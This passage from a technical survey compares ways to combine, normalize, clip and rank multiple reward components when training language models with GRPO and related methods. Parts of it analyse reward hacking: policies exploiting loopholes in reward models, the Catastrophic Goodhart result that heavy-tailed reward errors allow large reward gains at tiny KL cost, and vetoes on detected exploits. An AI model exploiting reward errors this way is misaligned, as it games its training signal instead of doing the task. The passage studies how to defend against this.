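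In training, the reward part of the method raised accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point over the same algorithm with z-scores, averaged over three runs and five mathematics benchmarks. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of this gain. One of them, AIME 2025, has 30 problems, so its gain of 3.3 points amounts to one extra problem solved. The full method gained 4.0 points, but it also changes how the algorithm combines token probabilities.

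### Median-centred GRPO

The contamination test suggests that a robust centre is of little use by itself, but changing the centre can help when groups are small. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, points out that one high score in a small group raises the mean so much that decent responses fall below it. Their advantages become negative, and the update makes them less likely. In our batch, for example, the helpfulness scores of all seven ordinary responses are below the mean of 1.75, but those of E, F and G are above the median of 0.8.

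Kim replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. The method samples one extra response to make the group size odd. The middle response then has an advantage of zero, and the update leaves it out.

To see how much sign errors matter, Kim flipped the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training. Flipping 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. The next table gives the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K. The middle column is a control that also samples an extra response, but it keeps the mean and drops the response with the smallest advantage.

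| Responses used per prompt | GRPO (%) | GRPO with an extra response (%) | Median-centred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

The extra response alone can't explain the improvement. Dividing by the MAD instead of the standard deviation could explain part of it, since the MAD is usually smaller and so makes the advantages larger. The benefit disappears in this experiment with eight responses, although a 4-billion-parameter model in another experiment still gained 2.6 points with eight.

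These rewards came from checking answers and had a low maximum, so no score could be extreme. A learned score with no maximum can be, and the same two statistics put H far ahead in the shared batch. Pass-or-fail components cause another problem because, in an odd-sized group, the more common outcome is the median, so more than half of the distances are zero and the MAD is zero too. The size of the advantages then depends on the small constant that Kim adds to prevent division by zero. All of Kim's main experiments used a single objective, and the paper does not establish whether the method helps with several.

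### Clipping the scores of a rubric

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clips each component before adding it to the others. Each component is the score a language model judge gives on one criterion of a rubric, such as "mentions the deadline". The score is the log-probability that the judge answers yes minus the log-probability that it answers no.

A criterion's gain is the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. With equal weights, a criterion with twice the gain has twice the effect on the total. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 9.3, so equally weighted criteria had quite unequal influence.

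To correct for unequal gains, Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. This made the rankings worse. With the Mistral judge's scores, the share of groups ordered entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. With a stronger judge and another dataset, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

To explain this, they split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

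- the difference that would remain if all gains were equal, which depends only on how many more criteria one response satisfies;
- the effect of unequal gains, which favours the response that satisfies the high-gain criteria;
- noise, meaning how far the judge's scores differ from its usual scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria.

Equalizing the gains removes the second part but can enlarge the third. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and both have noise of about 2. Dividing by the gains leaves noise of 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second, so the criterion that the judge measures least reliably now contributes most of the noise. The researchers also estimated the gains separately in each group, sometimes from only six responses, which may have added more error. Standardization carries the same risk for any component that hardly distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

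Their alternative, Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), limits large contributions without equalizing the small ones:

1. Pool the scores of all responses on all criteria for one prompt and sort them.
2. Divide the sorted list into a low and a high part, at the point where the scores lie closest to the median of their own part.
3. Use the two medians as the floor and the ceiling for every score.
4. Average the clipped scores of each response.

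For example, suppose response X satisfies two of three criteria and scores 4, 4 and −10, while Y satisfies only the third and scores −3, −3 and 20. The unclipped sums are −2 for X and 14 for Y, so Y ranks higher. Clipping each score to between −4 and 5 gives X 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 and Y −3 − 3 + 5 = −1, so X correctly ranks higher.

Here is the percentage of groups in the correct order under each method. PointRubric and RubricHub-6 are sets of responses with known labels, and the larger judge is a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters.

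| Scores | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Two levels (yes or no) | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Sigmoid | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Ceiling only | 77.5 | 16.1 | 86.6 | 40.5 |
| DCC | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Quantizing to two levels does worst, mainly because it creates many ties. DCC beats the raw scores in all four columns, but on a further test split that weighted some criteria more than others, it got 81.0% with the Qwen judge, while the raw scores got 81.6%. The ceiling alone does almost as well as the full method. Over all 1,964 combinations of judge and group, it orders 1,004 correctly and the full method orders 1,007.

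Fan and colleagues also trained a Mistral model with GRPO on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds per method. On WritingBench, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores, 48.5 with a sigmoid and 52.2 with DCC. The standard deviations across seeds were below 0.5. GRPO standardizes the total, so a difference in overall scale can't explain the result. This is direct evidence that clipping each component before the sum can improve a policy. However, all the components were scores of the same kind from the same judge, and these are easier to combine than a reward model and a safety classifier.

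The common unit matters because DCC applies the same two limits to every component. If we pool the 16 helpfulness and safety scores of the shared batch, H's 9.0 is so far from the rest that it forms the high part alone, and the limits become 0.75 and 9.0. H keeps its full helpfulness score, and the lower limit raises its safety score from 0.10 to 0.75, the same as G's. Any sufficiently extreme score can set the upper limit in this way, but this is very unlikely with a large rubric. If 256 scores were divided evenly between two clusters 22 points apart, an outlier would have to lie roughly 2,800 points away to form the high part alone.

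### Moving windows and fixed ceilings

In Fu and colleagues' comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, clipping to a window around the running mean failed completely, while a fixed ceiling of 5.0 helped. This is probably because the window moves with the policy. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are clipped at one standard deviation above the mean, so the highest clipped score is 1. If the policy then exploits a loophole that raises the mean to 4, the highest clipped score becomes 5, and the policy gains almost as much as it would have without clipping. Under a fixed ceiling of 1, scores above 1 would earn nothing extra.

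GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the window's upward movement within a group. But the responses with the highest raw scores still tend to get positive advantages at every stage, so the policy still has an incentive to raise the raw score. With a fixed ceiling, by contrast, all eight responses eventually reach the limit and tie, and the component stops pushing the policy toward higher scores.

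This explanation is an inference from the formulas. It is consistent with the good performance of min-max scaling, which also used a moving minimum and maximum. Min-max output always lies between 0 and 1, however far the raw scores rise, which limits the total gain that can offset the KL penalty, while the moving clip's output has no such limit. A run with the clip window frozen at its initial position would test the explanation directly.

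DCC's window also moves, because the method recomputes it for every group. Fan and colleagues trained for one pass through the data and didn't test for reward hacking, so their good results don't show that the method would resist it in longer training.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking if the errors in the reward have a heavy tail. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error.

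Their proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. It only changes how often the score exceeds some very high threshold t, raising this probability to c/t. These responses score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average reward. If p(t) is the probability that the reference policy exceeds t, the cost is

KL ≈ (c/t) · ln((c/t)/p(t))

As t grows, c/t shrinks, while the logarithm grows because the reference policy exceeds t less often. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. The table shows the KL divergence from the reference policy when the average reward rises by at least 10 points, under two kinds of tail.

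| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (p = 1/t³) | KL, exponential tail (p = e⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Since c can be any number, a policy can gain unlimited reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero. If true utility has a light tail, the extreme scores come from errors, and average true utility stays close to that of the reference policy. A tighter KL limit doesn't rule this out, because the required divergence can be as small as we like.

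The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues stress that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary model outputs looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences that exploit the larger model. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

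Light-tailed errors are not enough on their own either. Kwa and colleagues show that they are enough if the errors are also independent of true utility. Without independence, the largest errors may occur only on mediocre responses, which can still get the highest scores.

Bounding the reward removes the catastrophic case. If all scores lie within a range of width w, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward:

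gain ≤ w · √(KL/2)

With a range w of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.0003, the gain can't exceed 0.012, so a small divergence again means a small gain. For a sum of components, w is finite only if every component is bounded. The developer also has to bound each response's score. Passing the average reward through a sigmoid wouldn't help, since rare, enormous scores could still produce a high average.

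Some extreme scores reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose reward is its profit, which is heavy-tailed. If the developer clips the profit, the program gets the same reward whether it loses a large sum or everything, so it has no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

A bound also doesn't stop training from favoring an exploit, because the exploit can still receive the highest possible score. Suppose that out of 1,000 responses from the reference policy, one exploits a loophole, ten are good enough to reach the ceiling without it, and the rest score lower. If training pushes the policy until every response scores at the ceiling, one response in 11 will use the loophole. If the developer sets the ceiling so high that only the exploit reaches it, every response will use the loophole. A second component can break the tie at the ceiling, as safety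 does for H, provided that it scores the exploit lower and the ceiling is low enough for the difference to matter.

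## Where the transform is applied: before or after weighting, summing and standardizing

To compute an advantage, a training program transforms each reward component, multiplies it by a weight, adds it to the others and standardizes the result. Changing the order of these steps can matter as much as changing the shape of the transform. For example, the same bound moves H to last place under one order and leaves it in first place under another.

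### After the sum, the order is already fixed

Suppose we apply a sigmoid centred at the median sum of 1.525 to the plain sums of the eight responses, instead of to helpfulness alone. After GRPO's standardization, H still comes first, and its advantage falls only from +2.63 to +2.44. Ranking the sums or applying any other increasing function also leaves H first, because these transforms preserve the order of the sums, which helpfulness's larger spread had already determined. A ceiling on the sums can at most tie other responses with H for first place.

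*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that summing reward components first discards the information needed to rebalance them. The paper trains models to caption images, with separate scores for precision, coverage and language quality. If GRPO adds these scores first, a caption's advantage depends only on its total, given the other captions in the group. An accurate but clumsy caption therefore gets the same advantage as a fluent but less accurate one with the same total. Transforming the total can limit how far a single response moves the update, but it can't rebalance the components.

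### Weights belong after the transform

A weight also has different effects on the two sides of a transform.

| Transform | Weight w before it | Weight w after it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardization or rank | No effect | Multiplies the component's contribution by w |
| Sigmoid | Makes the curve w times as steep but leaves its range at 1 | Widens the range to w |
| Ceiling at u | Makes the ceiling take effect at a raw score of u/w | Keeps it at u and multiplies the output by w |

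Standardizing a reward component exactly cancels any weight applied to it earlier, since (wr − wr̄)/(ws) equals (r − r̄)/s. If a developer multiplies the safety reward by 10 and then standardizes it, the multiplication has no effect. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that one reason to normalize is to separate a component's natural size from its importance, which works only if the weight is applied after normalizing.

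### GDPO

The main linear alternative to the nonlinear transforms is GDPO, a method by Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA. It has four steps:

1. Standardize each component within the group.
2. Multiply each z-score by the component's weight.
3. Add the weighted z-scores for each response.
4. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.

The paper motivates the method with an example of two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, the first of which earns neither reward. If the second response earns one reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (with the sample standard deviation), and it gives the same advantages if the second response earns both. Under GDPO, the sums are −1.41 and +1.41 when the second response earns both. The final step divides every sum in the batch by the same number, so this difference between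 groups remains.

Liu and colleagues also give a three-response example, but GDPO doesn't help there. Two responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's z-scores are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the negatives of these for the second. With equal weights they cancel, so GDPO's advantages are also zero.

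Within a single group, GDPO is still a weighted sum. It multiplies each raw score by w/s, where w is the component's weight and s is its standard deviation in the group, so it also creates ties, but at different combinations of scores. Its main contribution is to adapt the weights to each component's spread. Ichihara and colleagues proved that standardizing components separately gives them equal influence when they are uncorrelated.

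For a pass-or-fail component with pass rate p, the gap between a pass and a fail becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is 2.0 when half the group passes and 4.1 when 15 of 16 do. Relative to a pass, GDPO therefore penalizes a rare failure on an easy component about twice as heavily as a failure on a component that half the group passes.

### Results on tools, mathematics and code

All of Liu and colleagues' main experiments combine several reward components. In the first, Qwen2.5 models learn to call external tools, and the components are a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five training runs.

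| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division by s | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The third row shows what can happen when nothing rescales a narrow component. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division makes training unstable. A simpler possibility is that the format score was too weak, since its range was a sixth of the correctness score's. In groups where all responses are equally correct, dividing by s enlarges the format differences to full size, and without the division they stay small.

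The mathematics experiment trained three models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The extra penalty on rare failures could explain this pattern, since almost every response soon stayed within the length limit. Unequal reward ranges can't explain it, because both rewards run from 0 to 1.

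Training shortened the answers but also lowered accuracy on the AIME competition problems. The three untrained models scored 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7%. They scored 29.4%, 53.1% and 56.9% after training with GDPO, and lower still with GRPO, at 23.1%, 50.2% and 54.6%.

Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a clearer effect. With GDPO, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Even when components have equal influence, a model can still learn the easier one first.

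On four programming benchmarks, models trained with two rewards passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases under GDPO than under GRPO. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but the GDPO models produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

Some runs failed to converge without the batch step. The sum of K uncorrelated z-scores has a standard deviation of √K, so without this step each additional component would enlarge the updates.

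Standardizing the sum over the batch also avoids enlarging small totals in groups where the components conflict, such as the shared one. The summed z-scores in that group have a standard deviation of only 0.37, so standardizing within the group would turn H's total of +0.22 into an advantage of +0.59. If the components are uncorrelated in most other groups, the batch standard deviation is about 1.41, and H's advantage is only +0.15.

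### A text-to-image system from 2026

Other developers have adopted GDPO's separate normalization. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combine three scores for generated images. The first comes from a Bradley–Terry model of human preferences, the second measures whether the image contains what the prompt asks for, and the third measures whether it avoids unwanted additions. They standardize each score, add them with equal weights (the third counts only for prompts that call for strict adherence), and clip the final advantage to between −5 and 5.

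The system applies a veto after standardizing the scores and before adding them. If a detector finds a known exploit, such as garbled text that nobody requested, the system sets any positive preference z-score to zero. The veto has to follow standardization because a z-score of zero is the average, while a raw Bradley–Terry score of zero has no particular meaning. In the shared batch, a veto would cut H's helpfulness z-score from 2.63 to 0 and leave H with a total of −2.41, the lowest of the eight.

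With one of the two preference models the researchers tried, images from the policy trained with the veto beat the original model's in 63.5% of comparisons scored by an automatic judge. The rate was 52.6% when they instead added the detector's verdict as a fourth score. A policy trained without any detectors reached 64.2%, so the result favours the veto over adding the verdict as a score, but not over leaving detectors out. The ablations don't compare normalizing each score separately with adding raw scores, and every result comes from a single seed.

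Unlike GDPO, this system computes each component's mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, so differences between prompts add to the standard deviation. If preference scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3, the batch standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. After standardizing, the preference scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of only about 0.32. The veto can also fail when every preference score for a prompt is below the batch average, because an exploit then has no positive score to remove and can keep its lead.

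### Standardization can undo a bound

A sigmoid's narrow output range limits a component's influence only if later steps don't rescale the output. Suppose a component's eight raw scores lie between 4.6 and 5.8, and a sigmoid centred on zero maps them to evenly spaced values from 0.990 to 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.0023. These values would have almost no effect if added directly to a safety component with a standard deviation of 0.25. But if each component is standardized before summing, they become z-scores from −1.53 to +1.53, just as eight scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1 would, so the saturated component has as much influence as any other.

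Fixed-spacing ranks enlarge near-ties in the same way without any division, and standardizing the ranks can't reveal that the original gaps were tiny.

Standardization preserves only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A transform applied beforehand still protects against an outlier if it moves the outlier closer to the other scores relative to their spread. If it shrinks every gap by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation undoes the change. The table shows the results of applying different sequences of steps to the shared batch, each followed by GRPO's usual standardization of the totals. The sigmoid has a steepness of 1 and is centred on the median of the values it transforms.

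| Steps before GRPO standardizes the total | H's place | H's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Add raw scores, apply sigmoid to the sum | First | +2.44 |
| Standardize each component, add | Third | +0.59 |
| Standardize each component, apply tanh to each, add | Fifth | +0.20 |
| Apply sigmoid to helpfulness, standardize each component, add | Fourth | −0.03 |
| Cap helpfulness at 1.3, standardize each component, add | Last | −1.31 |
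| Apply sigmoid to helpfulness, add raw safety | Last | −1.44 |

Applying tanh after standardization cannot restore the differences among the other seven helpfulness scores, because H has already compressed them. In the fourth row, the sigmoid comes first but leaves H at 1.00 and the next response at 0.62, so H is still an outlier and gets a helpfulness z-score of 2.40. The cap works better because it removes H's lead over G. The last row keeps the full protection of the sigmoid, but only because the sigmoid's output happens to have a spread similar to that of safety.

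The safest general order is to limit outliers on the raw scale, then standardize, weight and add the components. If a component should lose influence when all its scores are nearly equal, the divisor used to standardize it cannot be computed from those scores alone.

### Group, batch, running and frozen statistics

The source of the mean and standard deviation also determines whether a later clip has any effect. In a group of eight, no z-score can exceed 2.65, so clipping at 5 changes nothing. Ban and colleagues' batches contain 48 prompts with 24 images each, or 1,152 images in all, so a z-score could reach 33.9. With statistics from earlier data, z-scores have no limit, and the clip becomes the main protection against extreme values.

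A running history is a compromise between current and old data. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), which describes an exploration method for reinforcement learning, keeps running averages of the reward, m, and of its square, v:

m ← 0.99m + 0.01 · (batch mean)

v ← 0.99v + 0.01 · (batch mean of squares)

The method keeps running averages of the reward, m, and of its square, v. It corrects both for having started at zero, then divides the reward by √(v − m²) plus a small constant for stability. There is only one reward, so the division keeps its scale steady rather than balancing components.

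Such a divisor reacts slowly. Suppose a component has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its standard deviation suddenly jumps to 10 because the policy has found an exploit. After one batch the divisor has risen only to 1.41, so the component has seven times its usual influence. After 100 batches the divisor is still only 8.0.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) alternates between training a policy and retraining the network that supplies its reward. It recalculates the reward's mean and standard deviation only after retraining that network. Between recalculations, a policy that improves can earn above-average reward, whereas constant recalculation would keep pulling its average reward back to zero.

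Running statistics protect better against rewards that are too large than against rewards that are too small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art, which rescales a critic's targets, on the simple game Catch with 12 seeds and, again, only one reward. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 gave a score of 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it. Dividing it by 1,000 left both versions close to random play.

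### Frozen statistics or an adaptive range

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, choose to freeze the statistics completely. Their medical question-answering model at the Chinese company Alibaba learns from components as different as yes-or-no rubric checks and unbounded reward-model scores. Before reinforcement learning starts, they sample many responses from the initial policy and record each component's mean μ and standard deviation σ. Throughout training, the component is then

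clip((r − μ)/σ, −5, 5)

The system weights and adds these values before passing the total to GRPO. Xu and colleagues argue that without a common scale, components with large values would mask small but critical ones. They also argue that statistics from the current policy change rapidly early in training, which shifts the objective and makes the updates oscillate.

The ten reference responses in the quantile example have a mean helpfulness score of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and a mean safety score of 0.725, with a standard deviation of 0.14. H's helpfulness is 29.4 standard deviations above the mean, which the clip reduces to 5, and its safety is 4.35 standard deviations below the mean. H's total is therefore 5 − 4.35 = 0.65, which puts it in fifth place with an advantage of −0.37. G is first with a total of 2.79. Without the clip, H would be first with 25.1.

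Frozen statistics also reduce a component's influence as its scores converge. Once every safety score lies between 0.97 and 0.99, the largest difference is only 0.14 reference standard deviations, whereas group statistics would rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1. The drawback is that any helpfulness score above 1.99 is capped, so a policy that improves past this point gets no further signal from helpfulness.

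Even with a fixed scale, trade-offs shift if the weights change during training, as they do in Xu and colleagues' method. Their first scheme adjusted the weights to make each component's average an equal share of the total. The weights oscillated and some components collapsed, which they attribute to not accounting for how hard each component is to learn. Equalizing averages was also the wrong target for GRPO, which subtracts the average reward. Their replacement scheme raises the weight of components that are below a target score or that indicate low confidence, and lowers the weight of components that are correlated with others.

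*Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a language model that writes and improves machine-learning programs, takes the opposite approach. Each program gets one task score, such as accuracy, so the system normalizes scores across tasks instead of balancing components. Scaling scores by the range from worst to best on a leaderboard, or between the theoretical limits, can give two meaningfully different programs almost the same reward, because the range can be very wide.

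The system therefore sets the range from the scores the policy has achieved so far, including those in the current group. The top is the best score. The bottom is the 16th-best score (or the lowest, if there are fewer than 16) minus a quarter of the difference between that score and the best. Programs below the bottom get zero. If the best accuracy is 0.84 and the 16th-best is 0.80, the range runs from 0.79 to 0.84. On a linear scale, accuracies of 0.81 and 0.83 then become rewards of 0.4 and 0.8, instead of the 0.81 and 0.83 they would get on the theoretical scale from 0 to 1.

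Standardization would cancel this stretching if every program in a group ran successfully, but the range matters when some fail. Suppose one program fails and gets 0, and the other two in its group have accuracies of 0.81 and 0.83. With the theoretical scale, the successful programs' z-scores are 0.68 and 0.73, so the update mostly rewards running successfully. With the adaptive range, they are 0.00 and 1.22, so only the better program gets a positive score.

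*Frontis-MA1* replaces standardization with an exponential weighting that favours the best programs, but that weighting also cancels a uniform change of scale. The combination of the range and the weighting raised the best reward per group above the previous design's, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The two designs address different problems. Xu and colleagues need the trade-off between several components to stay stable, and a changing range would disturb it. The programming system has no such trade-off to preserve, but it must distinguish between its current best programs. A developer who uses adaptive ranges with several components can expect the balance between the components to shift whenever one of the ranges changes.

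### A new scale needs a new KL coefficient

Changing the reward's scale changes its balance with the KL penalty. A sigmoid with steepness 1, as in PAR, makes the same β at least four times as restrictive.

The table shows how the optimal policy changes the odds between two pairs of responses, using helpfulness alone.

| Reward | β | Odds of G against F multiplied by | Odds of H against G multiplied by |
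|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1.35 | 2,200 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 1.34 | 4.5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.069 | 2.9 | 240 |

Keeping β at 1 nearly removes the incentive to prefer G to F. Lowering it to 0.25 restores that incentive and still leaves H with a far smaller advantage than under the raw score. The slope of the transform where most responses lie is a better guide for choosing β than the standard deviation of all eight raw scores. In the last row, β is reduced in proportion to that standard deviation, but the outlier H inflates the standard deviation so much that β becomes far too small and H regains much of its advantage.

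This correction applies to PPO when the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. In GRPO with a separate penalty, standardizing the total keeps the advantages the same size whatever the reward's scale, which is one reason PAR made less difference under GRPO. GRPO without division by s needs a new coefficient, as PPO does.

Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, are an early example of undoing a sigmoid before standardizing. The developers used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both with outputs between 0 and 1. They took the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise, so the two were never added. They then applied the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid and spreads out values such as 0.990 and 0.997. They standardized ("whitened") the result to make training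 more stable and balance the reward with the KL penalty, whose coefficient β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

If we treat the helpfulness scores in the shared batch as logits, this rule uses the logit of H's safety score, −2.20, instead of its helpfulness score of 9.0. After whitening, H has −2.50 and G ranks first with +0.93. The rule prevents H from ranking first by choosing between the scores before the logit removes the bounds, but this protection depends on the threshold. On Meta's test set, the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses. If H's safety score were 0.16 on an untagged prompt, the rule would use its helpfulness score, and H would rank first.

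## What is lost when the size of differences is removed

Ranking, squashing or clipping a score limits the damage from a mistake such as H's helpfulness score of 9.0, but it also shrinks real differences. The transform can remove information about how severe a failure is, how much harm a rare disaster does, whether a difference is real or noise, how high a score is in absolute terms, or how good an exceptional response is. GRPO's ordinary standardization has some of the same problems, so leaving out the nonlinear transform doesn't always avoid them.

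### Severity

F and H are only one rank apart on safety. The table compares the gap between F and H with the component's full range, from C (the safest response) to H.

| Transform of safety | F | H | Gap as a share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.60 | 0.10 | 59% |
| Standardization | −0.42 | −2.41 | 59% |
| Rank, evenly spaced | −0.71 | −1.00 | 14% |
| Quantile, ten reference responses | 0.30 | 0.00 | 30% |
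| Logarithm | −0.51 | −2.30 | 80% |

The simplest response is to rank only the component whose sizes are unreliable. If we rank helpfulness, scale the ranks to safety's standard deviation and add raw safety, H comes last with 0.48, just behind A with 0.52. When we ranked both components, H was exactly average.

Ranking within a group also hides how much more is at stake on some prompts than on others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives an example with three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one, an improvement worth 100, while Model B is slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 each. Model B wins two prompts out of three, although Model A is better overall by 100 to 0.4. The paper proves that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from wins and losses alone, because the same wins and losses can result from improvements of very different sizes.

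Group standardization has the same effect. With two responses per prompt, the z-scores are +1 and −1 however much the rewards differ, so training gives the same weight to a difference in style as to the medical error.

Choi and colleagues' case for ranks is a partial defence, because ranks discard little useful information if the sizes of learned scores are unreliable. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* agrees that such scores are unreliable but concludes that developers should collect better data. Its five annotators looked at more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated how much they would pay for the better response in each. This took them roughly 6% to 10% longer per pair than choosing a winner.

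The amounts annotators stated seem to reflect real differences in importance. One annotator gave 6.34 for getting a complete answer instead of a bare error message, but only 0.13 for a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family". On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response won. However, the annotators didn't have to pay these amounts, and the data measure a single overall preference, so they don't provide an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety.

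### Rare disasters

Suppose an agent can tidy a user's files in two ways. The cautious way always scores 0. The quick way scores +1 nine times in ten, but one time in ten it deletes something important and scores −100. The quick way beats the cautious way in 90% of comparisons, even though its mean score is −9.1.

| Average after the transform | Cautious | Quick | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | −9.1 | Cautious |
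| Rank, one against one | −0.8 | +0.8 | Quick |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.66 | Quick |
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Quick |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.7 | −10.3 | Cautious |

Under ranking, the deletion counts as one lost comparison. It scores only 0.5 below the cautious way under the sigmoid and 1 below it under clipping. The log-sigmoid preserves nearly all of the −100.

This problem arises when the policy lacks the information to predict which attempts will end badly. If the dangerous attempts contained a recognizable mistake, they would rank last, and training could make them less likely without discouraging the harmless ones.

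*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) derives what training on comparisons optimizes in tasks with many steps. Several attempts start from the same state, and the algorithm receives only which of two attempts went better from a given step onwards. The average update is an ordinary policy gradient, except that it replaces the total reward from that step onwards with the win rate against the other attempts still running, multiplied by the probability that at least one other attempt is still running.

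The best policy is stable under this update when outcomes are deterministic, but when they are random, the update can favour an action that wins more often despite having a lower mean. Yu's example is the file problem with −20 instead of −100.

Training with GRPO also led to the option with the lower mean in all 20 runs of Yu's simulations. Only advantages that were not divided by the group's standard deviation led to the option with the higher mean. In a group with one cautious and one quick attempt, the quick attempt gets a z-score of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.8, as with ranks. In a group with four of each, the quick attempts still average +0.52. Li and colleagues proved a limit on z-scores that caps the penalty for a deletion in this group at 2.65, whether the deletion scores −100 or −1,000,000.

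The log-sigmoid therefore protects against rare disasters only if the program doesn't standardize within each group afterwards. In a group of two, standardizing turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, whichever strictly increasing transform came before. Dividing by a number shared by all groups, such as the batch standard deviation or a frozen constant, keeps a large gap in one group larger than a small gap in another.

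Any floor under the log-sigmoid also has to be low enough to keep the cautious way ahead. With a 1% allowance for error, ln(0.01 + 0.99σ(x)), the cautious way still scores higher, at −0.68 against −0.74 for the quick way. With a 5% allowance, the quick way scores higher, at −0.57 against −0.64.

Yu found no detectable disadvantage to using comparisons in the other tests, which covered simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. The next table shows the average final return over ten seeds for a comparison-based method and for GRPO using the numerical returns.

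| Task | Comparisons | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 1,622 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 1,914 |
| LunarLander | 262 | 252 |
| Acrobot | −128 | −129 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but results varied so much between seeds that only the LunarLander results support equivalence to within 10%. PPO with numerical rewards and a critic reached 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about three times the result with comparisons, but it did worse on LunarLander.

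All these runs used small networks and a single reward, so they did not test the balance between reward components. They also provide little evidence about rare large losses, because the tasks were not designed around them. Yu warns that comparisons alone give such losses too little weight.

### Near-ties and noise

Ranking spreads eight helpfulness scores between 1.000 and 1.007 as widely as it spreads the scores of A to H. Choi and colleagues want this effect because they aim to amplify small but reliable differences, although small differences are often the least reliable.

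Group standardization also amplifies small differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, considers a group of eight responses in which seven rewards are equal and one is a single scoring step higher. Using the sample standard deviation, the higher response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. The advantages are the same when one recommendation is completely correct and the other seven fail.

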